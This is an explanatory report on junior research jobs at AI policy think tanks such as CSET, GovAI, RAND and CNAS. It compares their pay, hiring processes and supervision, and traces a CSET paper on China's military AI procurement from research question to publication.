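# Junior research roles at AI policy think tanks as a training path

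## What the jobs are and who offers them

A think tank is an organisation outside government that researches policy questions to influence decisions. Several, most of them in Washington, DC, now work on artificial intelligence, including questions such as which chips the United States should let China buy, how armed forces should use AI, and what governments should require of the companies that build the most capable systems. People early in their careers do much of the work, with titles such as research assistant, research analyst or junior fellow. They read, gather data and write under supervision, and often do administrative tasks such as booking rooms. Most leave within a few years, partly because think tanks have few mid-level posts, and people who know Washington advise applicants to see the job as one stage in a policy career.

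Most public information about these jobs comes from employers' job notices and descriptions of themselves. The notices are good evidence of pay, contract length and formal requirements, but weaker evidence of what the daily work is like. An organisation's account of its own influence deserves the same scepticism as any advertisement.

### Three kinds of think tank

Scholars of American think tanks usually sort them into three types. Academic-style institutes, nicknamed "universities without students", let researchers or teams set their own agendas and raise money from foundations, companies and sometimes governments. Contract researchers answer specific questions for a paying client, normally a government department. Advocacy organisations start from a position and spend much of their effort promoting it to people who can act on it.

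In AI policy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown University, is closest to the academic type. RAND, a nonprofit since 1948, is the standard example of a contract researcher. Its Project AIR FORCE and Arroyo Center work for the US Air Force and Army, and RAND placed doctoral students in both for the summer of 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre Washington group with a technology policy programme, is closer to the advocacy type.

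These labels are approximate. Donors support much of the research in RAND's AI centre, and RAND describes that research as "independently initiated", so a junior researcher there may have more in common with one at CSET than with a RAND colleague on an Air Force project. The type of organisation is still a fair first indication of who chooses the research question. In contract research the client chooses it, while an advocacy organisation may have partly settled its conclusion before the research starts.

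### Whom a junior works for

A think tank's structure matters at least as much as its type, because it determines who supervises a junior researcher. CSET runs its research centrally. Its leadership approves research proposals, and staff join one of a handful of research areas that the whole organisation has agreed on. According to its 2026 job notice, each research analyst reports to the lead of a research area and works with fellows, data scientists and other analysts across the organisation.

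The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), founded in 1962, has some 275 employees, but its overall size matters little to a junior researcher because it is divided into programmes with their own directors, subjects and ways of working. Its website lists three programmes with technology or AI in their names and another three on China, spread over several departments. A junior researcher applies to one programme and may see little of the others.

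Research associate jobs at CSIS can train people for work as different as data analysis and something close to broadcasting. CSIS's *Research Assistant or Research Associate* (2025) describes a job managing large datasets and running statistical models, preferably in the programming language R, at the Center for the Industrial Base, which studies defence manufacturing and government contracting. CSIS's *Research Associate / Associate Fellow* (summer 2026) describes a job at the Wadhwani AI Center leading research and production for a podcast on AI policy and regularly co-hosting it.

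At the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a junior researcher may support just one person. In 2025 its technology programme advertised a three-year post supporting one fellow or senior fellow working on AI risks. The post could serve as an apprenticeship if the senior person teaches well. If that person is too busy or leaves, the junior researcher has less other support than an analyst at CSET would. An applicant to CSIS or CNAS therefore has more reason to ask about the programme and the person running it than to go by the institution's name.

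### Four employers in 2026

**CSET** opened in 2019 within Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. It is non-partisan and writes mainly for national security policymakers. Helen Toner, who had worked there since it was founded, became interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). Its staff page, *Our Team*, lists both employees and non-resident fellows, who are affiliated with the centre but usually don't have a full-time job there, so counting the names would overstate its size.

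CSET's data work distinguishes it from the other three. It maintains nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, translates foreign-language documents on AI into English, and pairs its data scientists with its analysts. In 2026 it was also building a new research area on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The hiring round for analysts closed on 6 July, and CSET was still taking applications for a team lead after that, so some of the new analysts may have started before their manager.

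**GovAI**, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began at Yale University in 2016 and is now an independent nonprofit with offices in London and, since 2025, Washington. It aims its work at decision-makers in government and industry. According to GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff* notice of summer 2026, six researchers worked on US policy, and the organisation hoped to expand that team, potentially to dozens of staff.

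GovAI puts more of its effort than the other three into training people who will work elsewhere. Its full-time fellowship programme draws nearly 20,000 applications and takes more than 100 participants a year, many times the size of its US research team. Most people who say they were at GovAI were therefore probably there for a three-month fellowship. The fellowships run twice a year in both London and Washington, with about 20 people in each Washington cohort. London also has an applied track for people going into operations, communications or programme management.

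**RAND's** AI policy researchers worked in the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) until autumn 2025. On 1 October 2025, RAND merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST). TASP had also contained a team on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could match people at most intellectual work. By March 2026 that subject had its own centre alongside CAST in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, as RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) shows. An applicant interested in AI and great-power rivalry can now try both centres.

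CAST has more than 75 people, according to RAND's spring 2026 notice *AI / Bio Research Project Manager for CAST (Term)*. Its readers include White House and departmental officials, the British and EU governments, and industry. Its research ranges from computing power and the security of AI systems to pandemics. CAST is also developing "AI analysts" to do its own research "at machine speed and scale". Literature reviews and data gathering, the usual work of a first-year researcher, look like early candidates for this, though RAND has not said which tasks it has in mind.

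**CNAS** is a bipartisan defence and foreign policy think tank that Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded in 2007. Its Technology and National Security Program, which describes itself as a small and close-knit team, writes for US and allied policymakers, and its work centres on competition with China. The programme's 2026 post, advertised as *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*, mainly supports a project on "AI sovereignty", the attempts by middle-sized countries to build or control their own AI. The 2025 post had the same title but covered dangerous capabilities and how to govern them, so people hired a year apart would learn different things.

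### Titles, terms and pay

Job titles are a poor guide to seniority. A research associate at CNAS needs about two years' experience, while an "associate" at RAND needs a doctorate or equivalent work experience. A GovAI seasonal fellow may be an undergraduate, but a GovAI research fellow is an experienced researcher who mentors others, and CNAS fellows have research assistants working for them. The research assistant jobs that CSET advertised in autumn 2026 were for Georgetown master's students, and one involved sorting more than 14,000 pieces of space debris by type and owner.

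CSET states its pay range in the job notice. CNAS's technology programme gave no figure in 2026, but it probably pays close to the $55,000 to $65,000 that two other CNAS programmes offered at the same grade. The job board Jobera (2026) listed that range for the transatlantic programme's post in May, and CNAS's *Research Assistant/Associate* notice for the Indo-Pacific programme gave the same range in June. The transatlantic post is a two-year appointment, according to CNAS's *Research Assistant/Associate, Transatlantic Security Program* notice, while the 2025 technology post was for three years.

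RAND's advertised AI posts have shifted the most toward experienced applicants. In summer 2025, RAND invited people with a bachelor's degree to apply as technical AI policy associates, and the lowest of four grades paid $47,100 to $68,100. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) notice, from April, starts at $110,900 and asks for a doctorate, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's with five. The two posts are not directly comparable, because RAND was already hiring residents on those terms in 2025, alongside the more junior associates. But another RAND notice, from May 2026, starts at $90,400, according to a job board's copy of RAND's salary scale. These few notices suggest that the AI posts RAND advertised in 2026 were mostly for people who had already held a job, but they cannot establish that RAND has stopped hiring new graduates for AI work.

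RAND also lengthened its initial appointments. The 2025 posts ran for one year, renewable up to a total of three, and RAND presented the short term as a way "to create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change". The April 2026 residency runs for three years from the start, which gives a newcomer more time to learn.

GovAI offers a one-year visiting position, called research scholar, and three-month winter fellowships. The *Research Scholar* notice sets no educational requirement, although the strongest candidates typically have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience. For the three months, the DC fellowship pays a stipend of $21,000 (*DC Winter Fellowship 2027*) and the UK research track pays a salary of £12,000 (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*).

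| Employer and title | Date of pay figure | Usual length | Experience asked for | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, research analyst | July 2026 | No fixed term given | Bachelor's and 2+ years | $72,000–$80,000 a year |
| Jobera, for CNAS research assistant or associate | May 2026, transatlantic programme | 2 years (3 in the 2025 technology post) | Bachelor's; about 2 years more for associates | $55,000–$65,000 a year |
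| CSIS, research assistant or associate, Center for the Industrial Base | December 2025 | No fixed term given | Bachelor's and 0–2 years | $57,000–$63,000 a year |
| CSIS, research associate or associate fellow, Wadhwani AI Center | Summer 2026 | No fixed term given | Bachelor's and 2+ years, or a master's | $63,000–$105,000 a year |
| RAND, technical AI policy associate, lowest grade | Summer 2025 | 1 year, renewable for 2 more | Bachelor's | $47,100–$68,100 a year |
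| RAND, AI policy resident, associate level | April 2026 | 3 years, renewable | Doctorate, master's and 3 years, or bachelor's and 5 | $110,900–$152,500 a year |
| GovAI, research scholar | 2026 | 12 months, not renewable | No set degree; some relevant expertise | £75,000–£95,000 (London) or $100,000–$150,000 (Washington) a year |
| GovAI, seasonal fellow, Washington | 2026, for January–April 2027 | 3 months | None set | $21,000 in total |
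| GovAI, seasonal fellow, London | 2026, for January–April 2027 | 3 months | None set | £12,000 in total |

Most realistic salaried offers in Washington for people who have just finished a bachelor's degree pay between about $55,000 and $65,000. CSET pays more but expects two years of prior work. People who can program earn still more. In a hiring round that closed in September 2025, CSET offered data research analysts $75,000 to $90,000 and asked for three to five years' experience, including some SQL and Python.

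### Jobs, fellowships and placements

Junior research posts at AI policy think tanks can differ widely in length and daily work, though career advice often groups them together as "think tank experience". A research assistant at CNAS may have worked there for two or three years, and a GovAI seasonal fellow for twelve weeks.

In a salaried job, junior staff work on the employer's agenda, and their training is a by-product of that work rather than a designed course. The 2025 CNAS technology notice lists expense reports and travel bookings alongside co-writing research papers, and CNAS requires a "willingness" to do the administrative part. The work can still be good training, since a person who has chased a late chapter, briefed a visiting speaker and drafted a grant report has seen how a think tank operates.

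GovAI designed its seasonal fellowship as a training path. Fellows spend the first two weeks surveying the field, settle on a research question with a supervisor, and then work towards a report, article or op-ed. They meet the supervisor weekly and attend seminars, workshops and sessions with outside experts. They practise choosing a question and finishing the work on time, but have fewer chances to learn how an institution handles a donor or a hostile reviewer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with hubs in Washington and London, runs a similar three-month programme. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lists pay of $18,000 for fellows and $24,000 for senior fellows.

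GovAI's Washington stipend is decent at $7,000 a month, more than a CSET analyst earns, not counting benefits. But it ends on 9 April, so a fellow without savings or a job to return to has to start looking for work almost on arrival.

In a placement fellowship, such as Horizon's, an outside programme pays the fellow to work at a host think tank or government office. Because this costs the host little, it can take on a fellow even when it has no vacancy. Fellows do much the same daily work as salaried junior staff at the same host, so they get similar training. However, they have to satisfy two organisations, and the host does not choose when the placement ends.

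GovAI's research scholars fall between these arrangements. They draw a full salary for a year, like employees, but choose their own projects, like seasonal fellows. Past scholars have used the time to take government secondments and to start a new organisation. That freedom suits people who already know what they want to work on, but a new graduate who doesn't may learn more from working to a manager's deadlines.

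## How people get in

GovAI publicly describes every stage of its fellowship selection, while CSET's notice for research analysts lists only what applicants must send. Neither organisation publishes how its assessors score applicants or how many they reject at each stage.

### From application to offer

GovAI used three rounds to select fellows for the Washington fellowship that starts in January 2027. In the first, it reviewed written applications and then gave selected applicants an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. In August, those who advanced did a paid work test (a short task that resembles the job) from home. The last round, in September, was a remote interview with reference checks, and GovAI expected to announce its decisions in October. The London research track ran on the same timetable.

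GovAI assesses applicants on quality of work, relevant expertise, judgement and team fit. Judgement here means a sense of which research questions deserve priority and which are feasible. Team fit covers openness to feedback, comfort in expressing uncertainty and a serious interest in working on the transition to advanced AI. GovAI doesn't say which stage tests which quality. The written application can show expertise and motivation, but the work test probably shows reasoning and clear writing better, because GovAI chooses the task. An interviewer can then challenge an applicant's argument and see how they respond. GovAI will also consider people who only show signs of developing these strengths, which leaves some room for newcomers.

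CSET asks for more at the start. Applicants for its 2026 analyst posts had to submit a CV, a writing sample of at least two pages, and a cover letter explaining why they wanted the job, which research area they hoped to support, and what academic or professional experience qualified them. The sample could be a class paper, though the *Data Research Analyst* notice, for a more technical post, describes the ideal sample as policy-oriented research. CSET's notice mentions no work test, interview or reference check. CSET very likely interviews candidates, but its jobs page mentions only that it will contact those it selects.

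A writing sample and a work test show how someone writes under different conditions. Applicants choose the subject of a writing sample, take as long as they like, and may have had a professor's comments on it. A work test is closer to the job because somebody else sets the question and the deadline. Applicants can now use AI to draft either one, and neither CSET nor GovAI sets a rule about this in its notice.

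Think-tank staff tend to mention writing before any other skill when they describe a good junior applicant, so the writing sample deserves real effort. Jarom Gordon, a recent congressional intern, gives advice on this in *Launchpad* (2026), the newsletter of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that trains people for technology policy and places them in jobs. Gordon recommends concentrating on one or two pieces that resemble what the employer publishes. For a think tank, that usually means a blog post or a policy brief, a short published paper that sets out a problem and recommends action. Gordon also warns that employers often treat the lack of a reference from a past supervisor as a bad sign.

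### What GovAI's numbers mean

The notice for GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* gives an acceptance rate of 0.2% for the fellowships, along with annual totals of nearly 20,000 applications and more than 100 participants. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 100 places for 20,000 applications is a rate of 0.5%. At 0.2%, a Washington cohort of 20 implies about 10,000 applications. Washington has two cohorts a year, which would account for all 20,000 applications and leave none for London.

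The figures could be consistent if Washington's 0.2% rate is rounded. A true rate just under 0.25% would mean a little over 16,000 applications for its 40 places. That would leave fewer than 4,000 applications for the 60 or more other places, a rate of at least 1.5%, which would make London about six times easier to get into. The 0.2% might instead describe one unusually popular round. GovAI doesn't say which period or cohort the rate covers, so it is a poor basis for choosing between the two cities.

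GovAI rejects nearly everyone who applies. The overall acceptance rate doesn't give a particular person's chances, because the figures count applications of every quality, and one person may apply more than once. Someone who has already written well about AI policy presumably has much better odds than one in 500. A low acceptance rate is also no evidence that the training is good.

The number of applications helps explain the automated test. Reading 20,000 written applications at five minutes each would take one person almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year. GovAI's research managers grade applications and conduct interviews on top of supervising about ten fellows each, so a filter that takes little staff time is appealing.

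### Junior jobs that ask for experience

CSET's analysts are junior staff, but CSET requires two years' experience in research and policy analysis. It also asks for competence with spreadsheets and familiarity with at least one statistical language or program, such as Python or Stata, and it prefers a master's. CSET doesn't explain how it counts the two years. Since it accepts class papers and asks about academic experience, someone with a research-heavy master's and a couple of internships might reasonably apply, and CSET encourages people who are unsure whether they qualify to do so. CNAS and CSIS, by contrast, advertise assistant posts for new graduates.

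Internships are the usual way to close the gap. A good one provides a reference, contacts and sometimes a published piece, and colleagues may pass on news of openings. Gordon suggests that interns choose a specific goal early, such as meeting people at particular think tanks and finishing one solid writing sample, because colleagues can help with that more easily than with a general wish to work in policy. But internships at Washington think tanks are competitive too, and master's students take many of them.

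People at Washington universities have an advantage. Local policy schools often teach in the evening so that students can work during the day. Some student posts at CSET are open only to Georgetown students, so even a stronger candidate at another university can't apply. A master's there can therefore be worth more for the access it gives than for what it teaches, but it is expensive and suits people who can already afford to live in Washington on little income.

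GovAI's fellowship, which is open even to undergraduates, is another way to produce a piece of research and find someone senior who can vouch for it. However, some of the people competing for places are much further into their careers. Past Washington cohorts have included senior government officials, Senate staffers, economists and military veterans, although GovAI says it tries to admit a good proportion of early-career people.

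The rules on work permits are firmer than the rules on experience. CSET won't sponsor visas for its analysts or help them relocate. Horizon requires fellows to already have the right to work in the United States. GovAI has the same rule for its Washington fellows, although it does sponsor US visas for the research managers who run the fellowship. For many people from other countries, London is the realistic option because GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa there, but that visa doesn't help them take a job in Washington afterwards.

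### Arriving with a salary already paid

Horizon's placement fellowship is another way in, and the host doesn't pay the fellow's salary. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces the terms for the 2027 cohort. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no doctorate. They can go only to think tanks, for six months, while more experienced fellows can also go to Congress or the executive branch and start with a one-year term. Horizon mentions a possible second term but doesn't make clear whether junior fellows can have one.

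Horizon doesn't require policy experience, though competitive applicants usually know a technology well, whether from courses, work or serious independent study. They answer written questions, do a short paid work test, attend interviews and supply references. *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) gives a limit of 100 words for each short answer, so applicants have room for only one or two pieces of evidence. The previous round allowed 200 words and asked for a CV of up to two pages, according to Opportunity Desk (2025).

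Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026. From January to March, fellows take a part-time remote course on how the federal government works and how to write memos, ending with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they look for a host organisation. They decide which ones to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most placements start in the summer.

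Fellows go through selection twice, first by Horizon and then by the host. Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a place and most receive several offers, which suggests that its own selection is much harder to pass than the hosts'. It received well over 1,000 applications for one recent round, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Talent)* (2026).

Programme directors at host think tanks often have more ideas for projects than money to staff them, and hiring even one assistant means finding a salary and benefits from a grant. Horizon pays its junior fellows $78,000 a year, plus $17,000 towards benefits, and the host directs their work. Horizon also screens and trains the fellows beforehand, and directors can see how they perform before considering them for a permanent job.

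Even with outside funding, a fellow takes up a senior person's time for supervision and can take two or three months to become useful. Think tanks therefore generally want a placement to last six to twelve months, so a junior Horizon fellow's placement is at the short end of what makes sense for them. Outside funding helps less with internships, which are often limited by a shortage of desks and supervisors.

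Another drawback is that someone who applied by the deadline of 30 August 2026 would start drawing the salary almost a year later, so this route is of little use to a graduate who needs work now. Participants can keep a job or finish a degree during the training, and Horizon Institute for Public Service accepts students who will graduate by summer 2027.

Horizon's Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme, may help some people who aren't ready for a placement. A final-year undergraduate who can't find a paid post may be able to get a few months of internship funding (Horizon Institute for Public Service, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026). Horizon planned for about 150 applications to the first round, received almost 350 and accepted 28, or 8% (Horizon Institute for Public Service, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*). The second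 cohort had about 45 people.

### Whether work tests beat a famous university

Some employers hide applicants' backgrounds from the people who assess them. Todd Moss, who runs the Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank on energy poverty, asks applicants three questions and reads the answers without seeing names or CVs. In Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, Moss admits to a soft spot for graduates of Tufts, Moss's own university, and says that acting on it leads to worse hiring. Some of the best people Moss has hired came from less famous places. Horizon also said in its previous round that it graded application materials blind.

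That is one employer's experience in another field, but research on hiring gives some support to testing people on the work more generally. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pooled studies from many occupations to compare how well common selection methods predict job performance, and corrected an error that had inflated earlier estimates. In the table, a correlation of 0 means a method doesn't predict performance at all, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. The last column gives the difference between white and Black people's average scores, in standard deviations.

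| Selection method | Correlation with job performance | White–Black score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| General mental ability test | 0.31, later revised to 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The work test predicts job performance fairly well, but a structured interview does so better on average, though less consistently. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers in the same way. Towards the bottom of the range that Sackett and colleagues report, the correlation with job performance falls to 0.18 for structured interviews and 0.21 for work samples. GovAI doesn't say whether its fellowship interviews are structured, and that could matter a good deal, since unstructured interviews predict performance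 less than half as well as structured ones.

Work tests aren't automatically fair, either. A gap of 0.67 standard deviations means the average white candidate scores higher than about three-quarters of Black candidates. Sackett and colleagues also caution that work samples are generally unsuitable for entry-level jobs that people learn after they are hired. A junior researcher should already be able to write a clear page from supplied material, so testing that seems reasonable. But a task that assumes knowledge of export-control law would mostly reward people who have already done a relevant internship.

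If GovAI's reasoning test works like the general ability tests in these studies, it looks harder to defend. Those tests have the largest score gap in the table and, on the revised figure, only modest accuracy. Employers long accepted the gap because they believed that giving the tests less weight would mean hiring noticeably worse people. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* (Berry, Lievens and colleagues) re-examines that belief now that the old accuracy figures have turned out to be too high. The test is at least quick and cheap, and GovAI combines it with other evidence. Such a combination usually predicts better than any single method.

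The very low figure for years of experience casts some doubt on CSET's two-year requirement. But it comes from many kinds of work, so it doesn't show whether think-tank analysts with two years' experience do better than those with none. Sackett and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover university prestige or name-blind reading. The main reason to hide the university's name is to stop assessors from favouring people like themselves. Hiding it can't undo the advantages that a well-connected university gave an applicant earlier on.

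Formal credentials may count for less in AI policy than they once did. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Horizon Institute for Public Service that people without them can now join the public debate much more easily, but that credentials and experience still help people get meetings with policymakers. A think tank that sends its junior staff to brief officials may therefore still give some weight to an impressive CV, even if it would pick better researchers with a work test.

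## What junior researchers do and what they learn from it

CSET expects its analysts to review literature, build datasets, interview people, summarise Washington briefings for colleagues and help with reports to funders. A job notice doesn't show how these tasks fit together or who catches a junior's mistakes. A published paper shows more of this if its authors describe their methods and thank the people who helped.

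### One paper from question to briefing

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, which CSET published in September 2025, investigates who sells AI to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its first author, Cole McFaul, was a senior research analyst, one grade above the analysts CSET was hiring in 2026. The other authors were Sam Bresnick, a research fellow, and Daniel Chou, a data scientist.

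McFaul already had a master's in East Asian studies and research experience at CSIS and Stanford. An older profile, the Atlantic Council's *Cole McFaul*, gives his CSET title as research analyst, and CSET's *Cole McFaul* lists work from March 2023 onwards, so he had been publishing there for about two and a half years. A first-year analyst would more likely help with some of the steps below than lead them all. The authors don't say who did what, so the account of who corrects whom is based partly on CSET's job notices.

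The authors first wanted to know how far the PLA relies on civilian companies and universities for AI, as China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages it to. Much of the buying is secret, so they narrowed the question to something they could count, the winners of the PLA's public contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. They excluded medical systems and left the PLA's requests for bids for a later paper. They defined AI-related contracts broadly, including drones and data labelling, and a stricter definition would have made the measured market smaller.

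Scoping of this kind turns a question that policymakers care about into one that the evidence can answer. At CSET, the research area lead and the leadership, which approves proposals, can correct a bad choice at this point. Correcting it then takes much less work than after months of data collection.

For the literature review, McFaul and colleagues traced the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. They borrowed the term "nontraditional vendor" from a Pentagon advisory board and redefined it as any company that doesn't report state ownership. They also checked their results against an Australian think tank's tracker of Chinese universities' defence ties. Of the 51 universities that had won at least two contracts, the tracker rated 14 as medium or low risk and omitted eight.

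From this, a junior researcher learns what others have established, which terms readers know, and where a new finding would surprise them. The best person to correct it is someone who knows the field well. One of the paper's reviewers, Tai Ming Cheung, had written several of the works it cites.

To build the dataset, the authors searched for possible AI contracts with a list of Chinese keywords, then classified the results in two ways. They checked the project titles against longer keyword lists, and they used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to compare each notice with their definition. They accepted the answer when the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. This left 2,857 notices, from which the same model extracted the winner, the bidders and the price.

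People then used company websites and registration records to find the founding date, headquarters and owner of each of the 439 organisations that had won at least twice. Crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies left 338 organisations. This part of the job teaches programming, careful record-keeping and consistency over hundreds of small decisions.

CSET's data team guides analysts in such work, and here a data scientist was a co-author. The authors also checked some of the model's answers by hand. They call the results accurate but don't give an error rate. If the keywords and the model made the same mistake about a notice, the authors would have caught it only if that notice was in the sample they checked.

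Interviews played no visible part in this paper. They do in others, and both CSET and CNAS list them among a junior's tasks.

Drafting meant deciding how strongly to state each finding. State-owned firms won the most money, $242.9 million compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors, but nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, 764. The paper lists four limitations, including that public notices may not represent everything the PLA buys.

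McFaul and colleagues found that the vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for and the state firms 63%, which they take as a sign that state firms face real competition. They could have been more cautious about this result. They warn that the notices name only the three most competitive bidders, but they calculated these rates only for organisations that had already won at least twice, which would push up the rate for every group. A supervisor should catch this kind of problem in a draft. According to CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead* notice, leads edit other researchers' work for methodological rigour and tone.

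Many people checked the paper before publication. The authors thank three reviewers, one of them anonymous, and seven other people, including CSET's associate director of analysis, for feedback and assistance. A fact-checker, an editor and a translator also worked on it. Responding to reviewers takes skill because a junior author has to decide which objections require a change and explain why the others don't.

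Even so, some errors got through. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, but the paper reports a 16% increase over seven months. Neither error affects the argument. Expert reviewers tend to check the reasoning rather than the arithmetic, so whoever built the spreadsheet should recalculate every figure in the final text.

Publication also involved publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the story as an exclusive, and CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes McFaul's and Bresnick's comments to the newspaper. The two also wrote an opinion piece that *Foreign Policy* published on 7 October, according to CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Military* (2025). CSET's *Events* page lists a conference in Washington on the same date, with a keynote by John Moolenaar, chair of the House of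 Representatives' China committee.

The findings were stated more boldly in the opinion piece than in the paper. The paper concludes that China's efforts to widen its range of military suppliers "may be yielding results". In the opinion piece, as quoted in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the authors wrote that their data "leaves little doubt" that military-civil fusion is a reality. Opinion editors want a clear claim, and a junior author has to learn how strong a claim the data can support.

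Presenting to officials is the hardest step to see from outside. CSET says the paper informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China, but it doesn't name a hearing or a letter. Sam Bresnick's CSET profile says he has briefed people across the government and testified to a Senate committee, while McFaul's lists publications and press quotes. Analysts at CSET help prepare and deliver briefings, so a junior author probably makes the slides, attends, and answers questions about the data. The author soon learns from the officials' questions whether the main point was clear. Writing the one-page memos that officials use inside government is a different skill.

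The research also led to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which used the requests for bids that the first paper had set aside. A junior researcher who helps build a good dataset can get several publications from it.

### Three ways to supervise a beginner

CSET, GovAI and CNAS give juniors much the same research tasks but supervise them differently. The table and comparison below draw on the organisations' own notices and web pages, which describe how each arrangement is meant to work. No study appears to have compared the results.

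| | CSET research analyst | GovAI seasonal fellow | CNAS research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topic | The research area, with proposals that analysts help to develop | The fellow, in the first two weeks | The programme or senior fellow |
| Who corrects the work | The research area lead | An expert supervisor | The senior fellow or project head |
| Who keeps it on schedule | The research area lead | A research manager | Often the assistant |
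| Other help | Data team, translators, other analysts | Other fellows, seminars, workshops | A small programme team |
| Time for a project | No fixed limit | Ten weeks | As long as the project's grant allows |

CSET gives its analysts the most people to learn from. They can present unfinished work in 45-minute sessions called Cool Casual Conversations, where colleagues can point out flawed arguments before a supervisor sees them. Junior staff from the analysis and data teams hold a monthly roundtable on their projects and career plans, and a weekly group divides up technical papers that nobody has time to read alone. CSET also offers workshops on writing and data, and introductory sessions on policy and the military.

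The research area lead still matters most, and may not be much more experienced than the analysts. To lead CSET's frontier AI team as a research fellow, an applicant needs a graduate degree and three years of research experience, only a year more than CSET asks of analysts. CSET requires significant experience coaching junior researchers only from senior fellows. Anyone applying for a junior role should therefore find out who the lead is.

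According to GovAI, each fellow has a supervisor who comments on the research and a research manager who meets them weekly to discuss goals, deadlines and the search for a next job. This is sensible because fellows may find it easier to tell a manager that they are three weeks behind than to tell the expert whose good opinion they want. Fellows also show each other unfinished work, as CSET's analysts do.

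The fellows have unusual freedom to choose a question. 80,000 Hours' *Think tank research*, a careers guide that draws on interviews with only three think-tank employees, warns that juniors have little say over their topics. But the fellows have only ten weeks left for the project, which would be very tight for building something like the PLA dataset from scratch, so they need a smaller question or somebody else's data.

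GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* notice allows anything from a blog post to a journal article. A fellow who writes a journal article will almost certainly leave before the reviewers reply, and may miss the press calls and briefings that follow publication. A fellow who writes a shorter piece has a better chance of seeing the whole process.

An assistant attached to one senior fellow, as in CNAS's 2025 technology post, sees less of how an organisation does research and more of how one experienced person works. The assistant may hear how the fellow handles a difficult official on the phone, and can get corrections within the hour. But the assistant also picks up the fellow's blind spots and has fewer colleagues to point them out.

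In the 2026 post, CNAS also expects the assistant to plan research trips and do field research abroad, including in low- and middle-income countries, an opportunity few junior jobs in Washington offer.

### Events, calendars and grant reports

The CNAS notice lists about 30 tasks, depending on how one counts. Roughly ten are research, writing or editing. The other 20 or so include scheduling meetings, taking notes, arranging catering, maintaining contact lists, running social media accounts, drafting grant applications and reports, and helping to interview interns. CSET's notice lists 12 duties. One is helping with grant proposals and funder reports, and none mentions calendars, travel or social media, although the notice includes the usual line about additional duties. GovAI's fellows do hardly any of this work, because research managers and other staff organise the events.

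The difference between the notices is large enough to suggest that a CNAS assistant spends considerably more time on support work than a CSET analyst does. However, these counts don't measure hours, and a literature review can take much longer than a catering order.

There is a good argument that time spent on events and grants is lost research time, because assistants postpone research to meet fixed event dates and grant deadlines. After two years, an assistant who has run 20 roundtables may have published very little, while an analyst of the same age has several papers to show an employer.

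Others see this work as practice for government. Even fairly senior government analysts spend much of their time preparing meeting notes, talking points and speeches for someone more important. An assistant who can work out what a senior fellow will need at a meeting, write it down briefly and follow up afterwards already knows a good part of that job. Juniors also have to explain why a project deserves money when they write grant applications, and they exchange emails with everyone who attends the roundtables they organise.

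Each view is right about some of the tasks. Preparing an agenda or a background note is good training for supporting an official. Updating a contact list teaches very little after the first time. Applicants can find out how much of each kind of work a role involves by asking the current assistant what they did last week and looking up what the previous one published.

### Whose name goes on the work

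People outside the organisation find out what a junior researcher can do from publications that carry the researcher's name. Future employers can read the work, and journalists know whom to call. McFaul's profile shows a record building up, from a study of South Korea's AI industry in 2023 to a long report on the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2024 and then the PLA paper, with more press quotes and opinion pieces along the way.

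CSET says its analysts are often first authors. Its annual report gives some support for this, with one opinion piece in *The Hill* that three analysts of different grades wrote without a fellow. They argued against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. 80,000 Hours lists the chance to publish with established scholars, sometimes straight after a first degree, as an attraction of think-tank work.

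The order of names also matters, because readers usually assume that the first author did the most. McFaul was listed first on the 2025 paper and last on the 2026 one. Some contributors are only acknowledged. The PLA paper thanks Seongeun Lee and Kristin Chang for "valuable research contributions", but readers can't tell what those were. An acknowledgement like this helps a CV, but much less than a byline does.

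At some think tanks, assistants mainly draft articles that appear under a senior person's name. An assistant who does this for two years may leave with no public record of the work. They can't safely submit the articles as writing samples, and nobody invites them to speak about them. If the senior person leaves or turns out to be a poor referee, the assistant may have little evidence of what they did.

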